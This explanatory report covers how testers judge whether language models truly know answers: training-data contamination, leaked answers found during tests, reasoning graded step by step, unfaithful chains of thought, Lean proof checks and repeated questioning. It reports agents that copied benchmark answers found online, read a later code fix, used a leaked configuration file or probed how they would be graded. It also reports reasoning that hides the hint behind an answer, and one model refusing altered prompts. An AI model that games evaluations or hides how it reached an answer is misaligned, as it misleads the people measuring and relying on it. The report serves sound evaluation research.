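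Spiesberger and colleagues applied several published filters, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and the Olmo team, to the duplicates they had found. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of them. All the filters together removed 11% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP ones. Most of these filters look for near-identical text, so a "decontaminated" training set may still contain most of a benchmark in reworded form.

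*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) examined whether having models rewrite web pages as training text increased contamination. A search for shared runs of ten words flagged at most 0.057% of the rewritten documents, which the paper calls negligible. But rewriting breaks up runs of ten words, so the low figure is weak evidence that the documents contain few paraphrased test questions.

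### Asking the model to complete a test question

Testers without access to the training data can give a model part of a test question and ask for the rest. If the model produces long, distinctive details that it could not have guessed, it has almost certainly seen them before.

OpenAI did this for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug-fixing tasks that human engineers had checked. It had GPT-5 question three other models for up to 15 turns about each task. Given little more than a task's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the bug report and the fix, including the exact line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and GPT-5.2 reproduced a fix from a short hint. Because GPT-5 had access to the fixes, OpenAI used a model judge to check that its questions didn't reveal too much.

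A model's failure to complete a question is much weaker evidence. The model may have learned from a paraphrase, or it may remember the answer but not the wording. Some methods look for subtler signs, such as whether the model assigns an unusually high probability to the text of a test question. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* cites evidence that these signs are often faint in modern models and that small changes in wording can change the result.

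*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) proposes comparing a model's confidence in a piece of text with and without other examples from the same dataset in the prompt. The examples usually raise the model's confidence in text that is new to it, but help less with text it has memorised. Datasets from the training data consistently score near 100% on this measure. But some datasets that the model never trained on score as high as 60% because they resemble its training data, so a middling score is hard to interpret.

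Another approach is to take away a model's search tools and see how much of its score remains. BrowseComp tests whether an agent, a model that can use tools over many steps, can find obscure information on the web. Anthropic ran Claude Mythos Preview on the test without web access or a separate reasoning step, and the model got 24.0% right, compared with 86.9% when it could search. In some of its longer answers, the model had worked out the solution from other things it knew. Counting only short answers gives 15.1%, which Anthropic considers a better upper limit on memorisation. Those remembered answers may well count as knowledge, but they aren't evidence that the model is good at searching.

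### Comparing old questions with new ones

If contamination inflates scores, models should do worse on questions they can't have seen. In the BenchMarker audit, ten models averaged 81% on questions that appeared online and 76% on the others. The difference shrinks to two points if each benchmark counts equally, and on several benchmarks the models did better on the questions that were not online. Removing the online questions left the models' ranking unchanged. Websites may also tend to copy easier questions, which could raise scores on the online questions even without contamination.

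A cleaner comparison uses problems published after a model's training cutoff, the date its training data ends. The 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad took place on 21 and 22 March, after Claude Mythos Preview's cutoff. The model scored 97.6%, while the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, whose public web data ended in May 2025, scored 42.3%. Neither model can have memorised the problems, so the gap must have another cause. Two of the three judges were Anthropic models, which could favour other Anthropic models, but the third, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found no faults in 58 of Mythos Preview's 60 solutions.

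Testers can also compare a model's scores on exams from before and after its training cutoff. A lower score on the later exam would suggest contamination, but that exam may just be harder. A steady score isn't conclusive either, since new problems can closely resemble old ones. Spiesberger and colleagues' experiment suggests that this resemblance can raise a score by many points.

### Changing the question

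A tester can also alter an old question so that a remembered answer no longer fits. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) explains that a model that relies on memory should keep giving the old answer after a small change in meaning, while a model that works out its answer should adapt. If the notebooks now cost 14 kronor each, the answer is 168, and a model that still answers "156" is probably remembering. Replacing the correct option with "none of the above", as Raman and colleagues did, works similarly. Rewording a question without changing its answer is a different test ("Testing an answer by rephrasing, implication and use").

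In an early study published in 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote GSM1k, a set of about a thousand new problems in the style of the word problems in GSM8K. Some models scored noticeably lower on the new problems than on GSM8K, while the leading models' scores hardly changed. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025), also from Scale AI, cites the result as evidence of contamination in a wide range of models.

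GSM-Symbolic, which Apple researchers released the same year, turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with changeable names and numbers. Most models did worse on the new versions, and much worse when a problem included an irrelevant remark, such as that some of the kiwis a boy picked were smaller than average. The researchers concluded that the models were matching patterns from their training rather than truly reasoning.

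Critics replied that many of the new numbers were larger, which made the arithmetic harder, and that many of the drops in score were small enough to be chance. A score of 90% on 100 problems has a standard error of three points, so a drop of two or three points means little. The irrelevant remarks caused drops too large to be chance, but they tested whether a model could ignore a distraction, and a model that had never seen the original problem could fail in the same way.

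Newer studies separate these explanations somewhat better. *MemoReason* (2026) gave nine models documents to reason about, then replaced the real people and places in them with invented ones. When this changed the correct answer, all nine models did significantly worse. Scores fell by around 10% on questions that required inference, and six of the models also lost between 4.7% and 7.2% on arithmetic questions. When the correct answer stayed the same, the change in scores ranged from a fall of 6.0 points to a rise of 1.5. This suggests that some correct answers on the original documents probably came partly from what the models remembered about the real people and places. If the invented names had only made the documents harder to follow, the models should have done worse in both cases.

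*MatheMagic* (2025) changes the rules of arithmetic so that the ordinary answer to most questions is wrong, and gives models worked examples of the new rules. Larger models such as Qwen2.5 32B partly adapted, but they still gave the ordinary answer more often than chance would explain. A program generates the questions, so the models can't be remembering particular ones. The errors look more like a strong habit, and people told that "plus" now meant something else would surely slip as well. A model could fail this test and still be very good at ordinary arithmetic.

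Changes to the text can also cause failures unrelated to memory. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 such changes to AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. The leading models were mostly unaffected, except that Claude refused many of the altered prompts. Open-weight models lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average, partly because the changes broke words into unfamiliar tokens.

According to *Benchmark Contamination*, a summary of Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, every model tested did slightly better on rewritten versions of CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts, than on the originals, so memorisation probably contributed little to the original scores. Anthropic couldn't easily create equivalent versions of MMMU-Pro, which also uses images, and left that benchmark out of its results.

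### Answers found during the test

A model that can search the web may find a copy of the benchmark, including the answers, while taking the test. This can happen even if the model never saw the questions in training, as with questions published after its release.

Looking up answers is legitimate, and it is a search agent's main purpose. But when an agent copies from a web page that lists the test question with its correct answer, it doesn't show whether it could have answered without that page, as it would have to for a user's new question.

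Han and colleagues tested three agents from the search company Perplexity in mid-2025. They counted how often the agents retrieved a copy of a test question from Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. In one case, an agent calculated an answer to a question from Humanity's Last Exam, found a different answer in a copy of the benchmark, and submitted that instead.

*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied medical benchmarks and searched for leaked answers on any website. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, reviewed tests that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran on programming and hacking tasks. It counted only attempts that succeeded because of what the agent found, and its figures are minimums.

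| Benchmark | Agent | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Sonar Deep Research | Questions with a copy found on Hugging Face | 3.4% |
| GPQA | Sonar Deep Research | Questions with a copy found on Hugging Face | 4.2% |
| SimpleQA | Sonar Deep Research | Questions with a copy found on Hugging Face | 1.0% |
| MedMCQA, medical entrance exams | Tongyi Deep Research | Questions with the answer found on any site | 24% |
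| MedQA, medical licensing exams | Tongyi Deep Research | Questions with the answer found on any site | 2.7% |
| Cybench, hacking challenges | Several models | Attempts that succeeded through an answer found online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Several models | Attempts that succeeded through a newer version of the code | 0.1% |

The rate also depends on the agent. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, but Han and colleagues found that agents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic almost never retrieved a Hugging Face link.

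The effect of these finds on scores is less clear. When Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%. These were about 3% of the questions, so the overall score would change by half a point at most. That could still matter on a benchmark where leading models have similar scores. Blocking one site also leaves copies elsewhere, and scores on Humanity's Last Exam fell when the researchers excluded pages published after the benchmark's release.

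Wang and colleagues report that scores were inflated by up to 4% on 149 biology and chemistry questions from the same benchmark, but this is probably too high. Tongyi Deep Research scored 24.8% on all the questions and 20.8% on those where its search results included no links related to benchmarks. This comparison assumes that the two groups of questions were equally hard, which is doubtful because on MedQA the agent did better on the questions without such links. The agent also found the actual answer to only three of the 149 questions, which could have raised its score by two points at most.

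A test can also contain its own answers. CAISI discovered that agents had found the solution to a Cybench challenge in a configuration file left accessible by mistake. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's o3 downloaded a later version of the software and read how its programmers had fixed the bug. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that agents have also looked for information about how a test would be graded.

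When Anthropic runs Humanity's Last Exam, it now blocks websites known to discuss the questions, has a model review every transcript, and marks an answer wrong if the agent took it from such a site. Hamin and Edelman recommend reviewing transcripts, closing loopholes in the tasks, and telling agents clearly what they may do. Wang and colleagues want agents to work in closed environments that contain no copies of the benchmark.

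An agent may find a leaked answer without needing it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes an improved check that flagged 11 BrowseComp answers from a team of agents. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran the questions, the agents got eight right. Anthropic did the same with 11 flagged answers for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and five were still right. The corrections lowered the Opus score by only 0.24 points and the Sonnet score by 0.55. Marking every flagged answer wrong would have failed the agents on 13 questions that they answered correctly without the leaks.

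### Private, dated and regularly renewed tests

Keeping a test secret is the surest way to stop a model from memorising it. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and called for more benchmarks that experts write privately. Until those were ready, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, which also draws on public code but showed fewer and milder signs of memorisation. OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* because about 30% of the tasks were faulty ("Wrong answer keys, unreliable graders and tests that miss what a model knows").

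Secrecy makes faults like these harder to find. When the questions are public, anyone can check the answer key, repeat the test or dispute a score. With a private test, outsiders have to trust whoever runs it. The questions may also leak if the tester has to send them to a developer's servers to run the model. Secrecy also doesn't prevent semantic duplicates. If the test's author writes an exercise about flattening a nested list, the training data will already contain plenty of solutions.

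Questions dated after a model's training cutoff can be made public, but they work only for a while. The 2026 olympiad was new to Claude Mythos Preview, but models with later cutoffs may have trained on its solutions. Testers need new questions for each generation of models, and the new set may be harder or easier than the old one. Regular renewal has the same drawback, as with AA-Omniscience in October. Testers can reduce this problem by running older models on the new questions, if those models are still available.

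When a program generates the questions, as in *MatheMagic*, anyone with the program can easily produce new ones. This works best for subjects with fixed rules, such as arithmetic, because a program can't vary a fact such as Astrid Lindgren's birthplace.

For benchmarks that stay public, OpenAI suggests protecting the files with a password and adding a canary string, a unique code that developers can search for in their training data so they can remove it and the text around it. The string only helps if developers search for it and nobody copies the questions without it. A benchmark can also have a public part, which anyone can inspect, and a private part with the same kind of questions. If the two parts are equally hard and a model does much better on the public one, contamination is a likely reason.

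## Correct final answers reached by faulty reasoning

A model can also get a new question right for bad reasons. Suppose a pupil has to reduce 16/64 to lowest terms on a private test. The pupil crosses out the 6 in both the numerator and the denominator and gets 1/4, which is correct. But the method is invalid, since it also turns 13/34, which is about 0.38, into 1/4. A grader who looks only at the final answer gives this pupil the same mark as one who divided both numbers by 16.

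Process grading means grading the steps of a solution as well as its final answer. It checks for something like the justification that the traditional definition of knowledge requires, and the first pupil would fail it. Most of the research concerns mathematics, where experts can usually agree whether a step is valid.

### How a wrong step leads to the right number

In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected solutions to olympiad problems from two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Several of the solutions reach the correct answer through faulty reasoning.

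Sometimes two errors cancel out. In one problem, an intelligence station has four passwords, and each week it picks at random one of the three it did not use the week before. If it uses password A in week 1, how likely is it to use A in week 7? The model wrote the probability for week n as 1/4 + (9/4)(−1/3)ⁿ, where the plus should be a minus. It then treated (−1/3)⁷ as positive, although an odd power of a negative number is negative. Together, the two sign errors gave the correct answer, 61/243.

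Other solutions generalise from a few cases. One problem asks when (2ⁿ − 1)(3ⁿ − 1) is a perfect square. A model found that n = 0 works and that n = 1 to 6 do not, applied a faulty test to two larger values, and concluded that only n = 0 works. The conclusion is correct, but the model gave no reason why n = 50, for example, should fail.

A model can also assume something that the question does not state. Another problem concerns a function with f(0) = 1008 that satisfies, for every x,

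f(x + 4) − f(x) ≤ 2(x + 1)

f(x + 12) − f(x) ≥ 6(x + 5)

and asks for f(2016)/2016. The model assumed that f was quadratic and got 504, which is correct. A proper solution adds up the first inequality at x, x + 4 and x + 8. This gives f(x + 12) − f(x) ≤ 6(x + 5), which is the same as the lower limit, so f(x + 4) − f(x) must be exactly 2(x + 1). But f need not be quadratic. It could include an extra wave that repeats every four units and starts at zero. The model got away with ignoring this because 2016 is a multiple of four, so the wave would be back at zero there.

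The most suspicious solutions seem to work backward from the answer. In a geometry problem, a model derived 5(x − 3)/(x − 5), where x is a side length greater than 5, and set it equal to 3, which is true only if x is 0. Yet 3 is the right answer, so the model presumably got it elsewhere, perhaps from a length of 3 given in the question. Another solution starts by giving a sum as 12. It then adds 1, 5, 9 and an unexplained "adjustment value" to get about 12, although the first three numbers already add up to 15.

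### How often it happens

Guo and colleagues had mathematics graduate students check models' solutions to 146 problems with a definite final answer. The graders counted the reasoning as sound only if every step followed from the question and the earlier steps. The models answered 117 of the problems correctly, but the graders found sound reasoning behind only 58 of those answers.

| Source of the problems | Problems | Correct answers | Correct answers with sound reasoning |
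|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese olympiad, preliminary round | 59 | 52 | 28 (53.8%) |
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) | 31 | 13 | 0 |
| OpenMathReasoning, a collection from an online forum | 56 | 52 | 30 (57.7%) |
| All | 146 | 117 | 58 (49.6%) |

The IMO result is the most extreme but the easiest to explain. IMO problems with a final answer often ask for all the functions or numbers with some property. Finding the answer by trying simple candidates is far easier than proving that there are no others.

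The overall figure probably overstates how many answers were lucky. In the password problem, the model correctly calculated the probability week by week and reached 61/243. It made the two sign errors afterwards, in an unnecessary check, but the graders still counted the solution as flawed.

Both models also date from early 2025, and newer ones seem to do better. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites one study in which models' answers were correct about 16 percentage points more often than their reasoning, and another in which this gap widened as models got larger. In its own tests, however, the gap was smaller for the largest and best models.

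We can no longer learn much about the best models from competitions that grade only the final answer. On the testing platform MathArena, described in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored 97% on both the AIME and HMMT, another American competition. Proof competitions are more informative because the marks depend on the whole argument. Claude Mythos Preview scored 97.6% on one of these, the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, so the best models now reason soundly on most problems at that level.

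Models have done less well in university mathematics. In *QEDBENCH* (2026), experts graded proofs by five models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The models did very well on topics with a standard method, but many of their other proofs scored around 0.75, below the pass mark of 0.9. These proofs looked plausible and had a sound structure, but a few subtle gaps invalidated them.

### Equal scores, different derivations

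Models can get nearly all final answers right on engineering problems and still make errors in their working. *ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) uses 150 problem templates from fields such as chemical and civil engineering. Each template is a short program that picks realistic numbers and calculates the final answer along with every intermediate quantity. Another program rechecks the arithmetic a model shows and flags any result that doesn't follow from the numbers the model wrote. In the benchmark's current version, 11 models each answered 15 versions of every problem. The table shows the top five models and the one with the most flags.

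| Model | Final-answer score | Correct answers with flagged arithmetic | Calculations checked per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 98.8% | 0.6% | 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.7% | 14.3% | 5.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 98.0% | 0.7% | 2.8 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 97.2% | 1.9% | 4.7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 96.9% | 7.5% | 3.3 |
| Qwen3-235B-2507 | 89.9% | 23.2% | 10.2 |

The top five models are hard to tell apart by their answers, since only three of the ten pairs differ by more than chance would explain. But about one in seven of Claude Sonnet 5's correct answers contained a flagged calculation, compared with about one in 170 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. A model that shows more calculations has more chances to make a mistake, which helps explain Qwen3's rate. The number of calculations can't explain most of the difference between Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM-5.3-Flash, because GLM-5.3-Flash showed nearly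 as many as Claude Sonnet 5 did.

A flagged slip may be trivial, because the program flags any incorrectly rounded result, such as 2.47 × 3.1 = 7.65 instead of 7.66. Domain experts confirmed 171 of 189 flags as real slips, but the model still reached the right answer in these cases.

The program also misses most of the faults. The program and a model judge that looked at the remaining steps together found only 36% of the flawed steps that experts had marked in solutions with correct answers. Gull and colleagues planted 60 misstated rules in such solutions. The program found none of them, and four model judges marked at most about a third as errors.

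Another measure is how many of the intermediate quantities appear in a model's solution. For correct answers, this mostly shows how closely the model followed the reference solution, since a valid shortcut loses credit. The measure is more informative for wrong answers. When the four lowest-scoring models got the final answer wrong, their solutions still contained 46% to 59% of the intermediate quantities, while coincidence would account for at most 17.5%. Experts also read 137 wrong answers from four models and attributed most of them to calculation errors. Grading only the final answer therefore also gives no credit for solutions that get most of the method right.

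### Errors that never reach the answer

A solution can contain an error that its final answer does not depend on. Reasoning models often try an idea, drop it and start again. In one chain of thought, a model first gave the mass of an ethoxy group, a common fragment of organic molecules, as 31, then corrected it to 45. A grader who fails any solution that contains an error would fail this one despite the correction.

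In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) mapped which steps build on which in 1,260 reasoning texts from five models. They used Gemini models to split the texts into steps, connect them and judge whether each step was valid. For three reasoning models (QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b), they then traced what happened to the errors the models made on AIME mathematics problems and GPQA science questions.

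| What became of the error | Average of the six model and test combinations | All 8,134 errors counted equally |
|---|---|---|
| It did not feed into a final answer | 79.6% | 82.8% |
| It fed into a correct answer | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| It fed into a wrong answer | 14.4% | 11.2% |

The paper reports the averages. The last column is calculated from its counts, and 95% of the errors counted come from GPQA. Either way, about four in five errors did not affect the answer.

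Lee and colleagues checked 30 of these unused errors by hand. In three cases the map had missed a connection, and in most of the others the model had abandoned the approach or corrected the error. The estimates for the smaller categories are less certain. When GPT-5.1 instead of Gemini mapped DeepSeek-R1's AIME solutions, the share of unused errors hardly changed, but the share that fed into correct answers rose from 3.7% to 9.2%. In another manual check, about a fifth of the steps that Gemini had marked as errors were not errors.

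These figures are shares of errors, not of answers, so they do not contradict Guo and colleagues. A single chain of thought can contain dozens of harmless errors and one that matters. The two papers also seem to have examined different kinds of text. QwQ-32B's chains of thought averaged 456 steps on AIME, while the solutions Guo and colleagues' graders checked averaged five steps. The graders were probably reading short write-ups that left out abandoned attempts. An error in a write-up is harder to excuse, though the model may have had a better argument in its chain of thought.

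A reasoning error seems less likely to lead to a wrong answer when a question lists answer options. For Qwen2.5-32B, an older model that does not reason at length, 3 of 83 errors (4%) contributed to a correct answer on AIME, which has no options, compared with 102 of 438 (23%) on GPQA, which is multiple choice.

### Whether the written reasoning produced the answer

Process grading relies on the written steps having helped produce the answer. Researchers call reasoning faithful if it reflects what led the model to its answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested this by adding hints to questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, faithful reasoning would have mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%. In the other cases, a grader would have seen an argument for the answer and no sign of the hint. Both models are old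 now, so the rates for current models may well differ.

Lee and colleagues hid one reasoning step at a time from the computation of QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B and measured how much each model's predictions for later steps changed. If the written reasoning mirrored the computation, hiding a step should mainly have affected the steps that build on it. But the measurements predicted which steps build on which barely better than a rule that links each step to the few just before it. This is only moderate evidence that the written reasoning is unfaithful to the computation, because a later step may repeat what the hidden one contained, and the measurements get noisier as the distance between steps grows.

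The written reasoning still has some value. When the three reasoning models commented favourably on one of their own steps, the step was correct 78.1% of the time, compared with 45.6% when the comment was negative. A model probably also needs to write out its steps in a long calculation, since later steps build on earlier ones. It needs them less when it remembers the answer, and the reasoning may then be only an explanation added afterwards.

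### Grading steps with people, models and rubrics

Researchers usually treat expert graders as the standard, so they can measure how often the experts agree but not how often the experts are wrong. Guo and colleagues had three different people review each judgment in turn. The password solution was still classed as flawed because of errors that did not affect its answer.

Expert grading is also slow, so researchers train models to judge individual steps. These step-checkers, or process reward models, learn from labels made by people or by a program. To label a step, the program has a model continue from it many times and counts how often the model reaches the correct final answer. This takes little human effort, but it brings back the original problem, since a bad step can lead to the right answer. When Lee and colleagues tested advanced step-checkers on long chains of thought, 24% to 51%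 of the steps the checkers marked as errors were plans or comments, which cannot be right or wrong.

A general-purpose model can do the same job with suitable instructions. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, tested four smaller commercial models, including GPT-5.4-nano and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The models judged 70% to 82% of steps correctly and found the first error in 58% to 66% of cases. Telling them the correct final answer did not consistently improve their results.

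Better instructions help models catch flawed solutions. Guo and colleagues built a checker that judges one step at a time and looks for a list of common errors, such as circular reasoning. They measured its F1 score, on which 100 means catching every flawed solution without a false alarm. With the checker, QwQ-32B's score rose from 53 to 74 and Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 76 to 83. Nearly all of Gemini's gain came from the list, and judging step by step without it slightly lowered the score.

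The grading instructions also have to suit the text being graded. The prompts in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) tell a model to stop at the first error, or to give full marks only if every step is correct and justified. That is reasonable for a finished proof, but a grader following these prompts would fail a chain of thought for a mistake corrected later in the text.

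On finished olympiad proofs, automatic grading now works well. For the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, *Beyond Benchmarks* compared the grades from a panel of three model judges with those after human review, and almost all were the same. ("Wrong answer keys, unreliable graders and tests that miss what a model knows" covers the faults that model judges have in general.)

In fields without proofs, a rubric can divide one large grading decision into several small ones. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (Lee, On and colleagues, 2025) builds rubrics from Korean court judgments. In one case, an insurer disputes a claim over a death, and one issue for the court is whether the cause was external. A model earns five points for predicting the court's order, up to two for raising the issues the court considered, and up to three for deciding them the same way.

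Two groups of lawyers graded 44 answers with these rubrics, and their agreement was 0.87 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Closed models from OpenAI and Google agreed with the lawyers at 0.62 to 0.74, and the small open model Gemma 3 4B at only 0.20. Gemini 2.0 Flash was too lenient because it accepted legal concepts that were similar but not identical to those in the rubric. A rubric based on one court judgment can also be too strict, because it gives no credit for good arguments the court never considered.

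### Formal proof checking

Mathematicians have a stricter method. A person, or now often a model, translates a theorem and its proof into a formal language such as Lean, in which every definition and step has an exact meaning. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows by fixed rules from the axioms and previously accepted results. The kernel would reject a proof that crossed out the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4, because no rule allows that step.

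Checking proofs by computer has quickly become practical for research. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* presented attempts at ten research problems and warned that their correctness was hard to establish without expert review. On 18 October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and they put the proof into Lean the next day. OpenAI released the written and Lean versions on 26 October with *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, which describes the written papers as "a form of raw research data".

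The Lean check shows that the theorem, as stated in Lean, follows from the axioms, so readers don't have to trust the model or hunt for subtle gaps like those in the university-level proofs. But somebody still has to confirm that the Lean statement matches the conjecture as mathematicians understand it, because Lean would also accept a proof of a slightly different statement.

With large releases, this becomes a lot of work. On 6 October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a broad set of results on open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counted 372 results, 42% of them with a complete Lean proof. Four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired another 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level.

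The check also covers only what is in the Lean file. In December, OpenAI released a counterexample to the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that any four-dimensional space with the overall shape of a sphere also has the sphere's smooth structure. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026), Lean accepted this one counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The accompanying papers also state that there are infinitely many counterexamples.

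A checked proof is good but limited evidence of what a model knows. A model can guess a number, but it has practically no chance of guessing a long formal proof, and it can't have memorised the proof of a problem nobody had solved. However, Lean would accept the same proof from a model that followed the argument and from one that tried thousands of variations until something passed. In the October release, the model solved 372 of about 4,000 problems, but that number alone doesn't show whether it could tell its successes from its failures before anyone checked them.

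The published material does not settle this either. Only ten of the 372 results came with the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen discusses an OpenAI proof that starts from a theorem Yuen proved in 2016 and goes beyond it. Yuen presumes the proof is correct, partly because it has a Lean version, but expects to need some time to digest it. Yuen calls the accompanying account of the reasoning "interesting but opaque".

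A formal proof of a short answer may show nothing about how the model reached it. Lean can confirm in one line that 16/64 equals 1/4, whether the model divided the numerator and denominator by 16 or crossed out the sixes. Most questions also have no formal proof. No axioms imply that Astrid Lindgren was born in Sweden, so for facts like this a tester has to question the model further.

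## Testing an answer by rephrasing, implication and use

In an oral exam, a teacher who suspects a lucky answer can reword the question, ask what follows from the answer, or set a task that depends on it. Testers can do the same with a language model. They can also ask a model the same question many times, which works poorly with people because they remember what they said the first time.

### Asking the same question ten times

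*Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counts a fact as known to a model if the correct answer is the most frequent of ten sampled answers to the same question. Another model, GPT-5-mini, counts how many of the ten match the correct answer.

This rule is lenient. A model that answers "Sweden" four times, "Norway" three times and "Denmark" three times would count as knowing where Astrid Lindgren was born, although most of its answers are wrong. A stricter tester could require all ten answers to be right.

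The choice of rule can matter a lot. Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. The first always gets the same 70 right and the other 30 wrong. The second has a 70% chance of being right each time it answers any question. The table gives the expected number of questions each model passes.

| Rule for passing a question | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| A single answer is correct | 70 | 70 |
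| The correct answer is the most frequent of ten | 70 | 85 or more |
| All ten answers are correct | 70 | 3 |
| At least one of ten answers is correct | 70 | 100 |

The 3 comes from raising 0.7 to the tenth power, which gives 0.028. The 85 is based on the assumption that the second model always makes the same mistake on a given question. If its mistakes vary, the correct answer will more often be the most common one.

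Both models score 70% on an ordinary benchmark, but asking again helps only with the second. A developer can sample ten of its answers to a question and keep the most common one, so the model has more information than a single answer shows. Each of its correct answers is still lucky in the sense used here, because it could easily have been wrong.

Ten correct answers in a row are only moderate evidence, because a model that errs a quarter of the time will get ten in a row about once in 18 attempts. The results also depend on the temperature setting. Suppose the correct answer is "Sweden", and a model gives it a probability of 0.4 and gives "Norway" and "Denmark" 0.3 each. The model is right 40% of the time at temperature 1 and 47% of the time at 0.5. At temperature zero it should say "Sweden" every time, so a tester will see perfect agreement even though the model only slightly prefers "Sweden"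 to each of the other two.

Feng and colleagues applied their rule to eight models, from a Llama model with a billion parameters to OpenAI's o4-mini. The models usually got all ten answers right for facts they knew by this rule, and none right for the rest. Feng and colleagues conclude that the models either know a fact with high confidence or are clearly aware that they don't know it. But a score of zero doesn't show that awareness. A model that names a former prime minister as the current one ten times out of ten also scores zero, and it may be just as confident as a model that gets all ten right. Many of the unknown facts in the study were probably newer than the models' training data, so some of the zeros likely came from confident, outdated answers.

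### Changing the wording

Repeating a question shows only how much a model's answers vary from random sampling. A model may complete one sentence correctly every time and fail every time on a paraphrase, as in the earlier example of Germany's capital. Fierro and colleagues noticed a double standard in research on editing facts in a model. Researchers often use a single wording to decide what the model knew before the edit, but require it to give the edited fact across paraphrases.

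A tester who combines the two methods, say with ten wordings and ten answers to each, should look at the results for each wording as well as the overall average. An average of 70% could mean that the model is right 70% of the time in every wording, or that it is always right in seven wordings and always wrong in three. In the second case, the tester should check what the three failed wordings have in common. They might contain an unusual word or ask a slightly different question. For example, "Where did Lindgren come from?" can reasonably be answered "a farm", and a model that gives that answer hasn't contradicted itself.

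The more serious problem is that a rewording can keep a clue to the answer. A model that infers Lindgren's country of birth from her surname will answer correctly however the question is rephrased, as long as the surname stays in it. "Where was the author of *Pippi Longstocking* born?" is a better rewording because it removes the name, but it also requires the model to know who wrote the book, or at least to associate the book with Sweden.

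### Reading a fact backwards

Crispin Sartwell's definition of knowledge as true belief appears in "Definitions of knowledge and the test each one implies". He does not think lucky guesses are a problem for it. As Fierro and colleagues explain, Sartwell holds that a guess isn't a belief, because "no belief stands in isolation". Anyone who believes something also believes many related things, which suggests that asking about those things could identify a guess.

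The most obvious of these is the same fact in reverse. In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported that language models often couldn't reverse a fact, which they named the reversal curse. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. For instance, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but couldn't name her famous son when asked about her.

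Some of that gap may reflect how much more people write about Tom Cruise than about his mother. To rule this out, the researchers trained models on invented facts that were always stated in one order, for example that Daphne Barrington directed a film called *A Journey Through Time*. When asked who had directed the film, the models gave the right name no higher probability than a random name. Yet they could easily reverse a fact that was in the prompt. They had trouble retrieving the fact from their parameters, and their ability to infer "has as a child" from "is the mother of" did not help them retrieve it.

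These older results are weak evidence of how often current systems fail. A reasoning model can now list several actors and check each one's mother before it answers, and a model with a search tool can look up the name.

It is also debatable how much a failed reversal shows. The model failed to produce Tom Cruise's name from a weak cue, much as people who can recite the alphabet stumble when they try it backwards, but it did not deny that he was Pfeiffer's son. A fairer test of whether a model accepts the implication would ask whether Tom Cruise is the son of Mary Lee Pfeiffer, and would include false pairs so that a model that always answers yes doesn't pass.

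### Implied facts and multi-step questions

Testers have to check that the second fact follows from the first. Fierro and colleagues ask whether a model can know that Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami if it doesn't know that he lives in Miami. But footballers don't have to live where their club is, and in 2023 Messi reportedly bought a house in Fort Lauderdale, a separate city to the north. A model that answered "Fort Lauderdale" could fail this test even if it knew where Messi lived.

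A multi-step question requires several facts. One example from Feng and colleagues' benchmark, TRACK, asks where the spouse of the current UK prime minister was born, so a model has to identify the prime minister, then the spouse, then the birthplace. If a model has a 90% chance of getting each of four independent facts right, it has only a 66% chance of getting them all right. A wrong final answer doesn't show which fact the model lacked, or whether it lacked any. Feng and colleagues therefore test each fact separately first, using the ten-answer rule.

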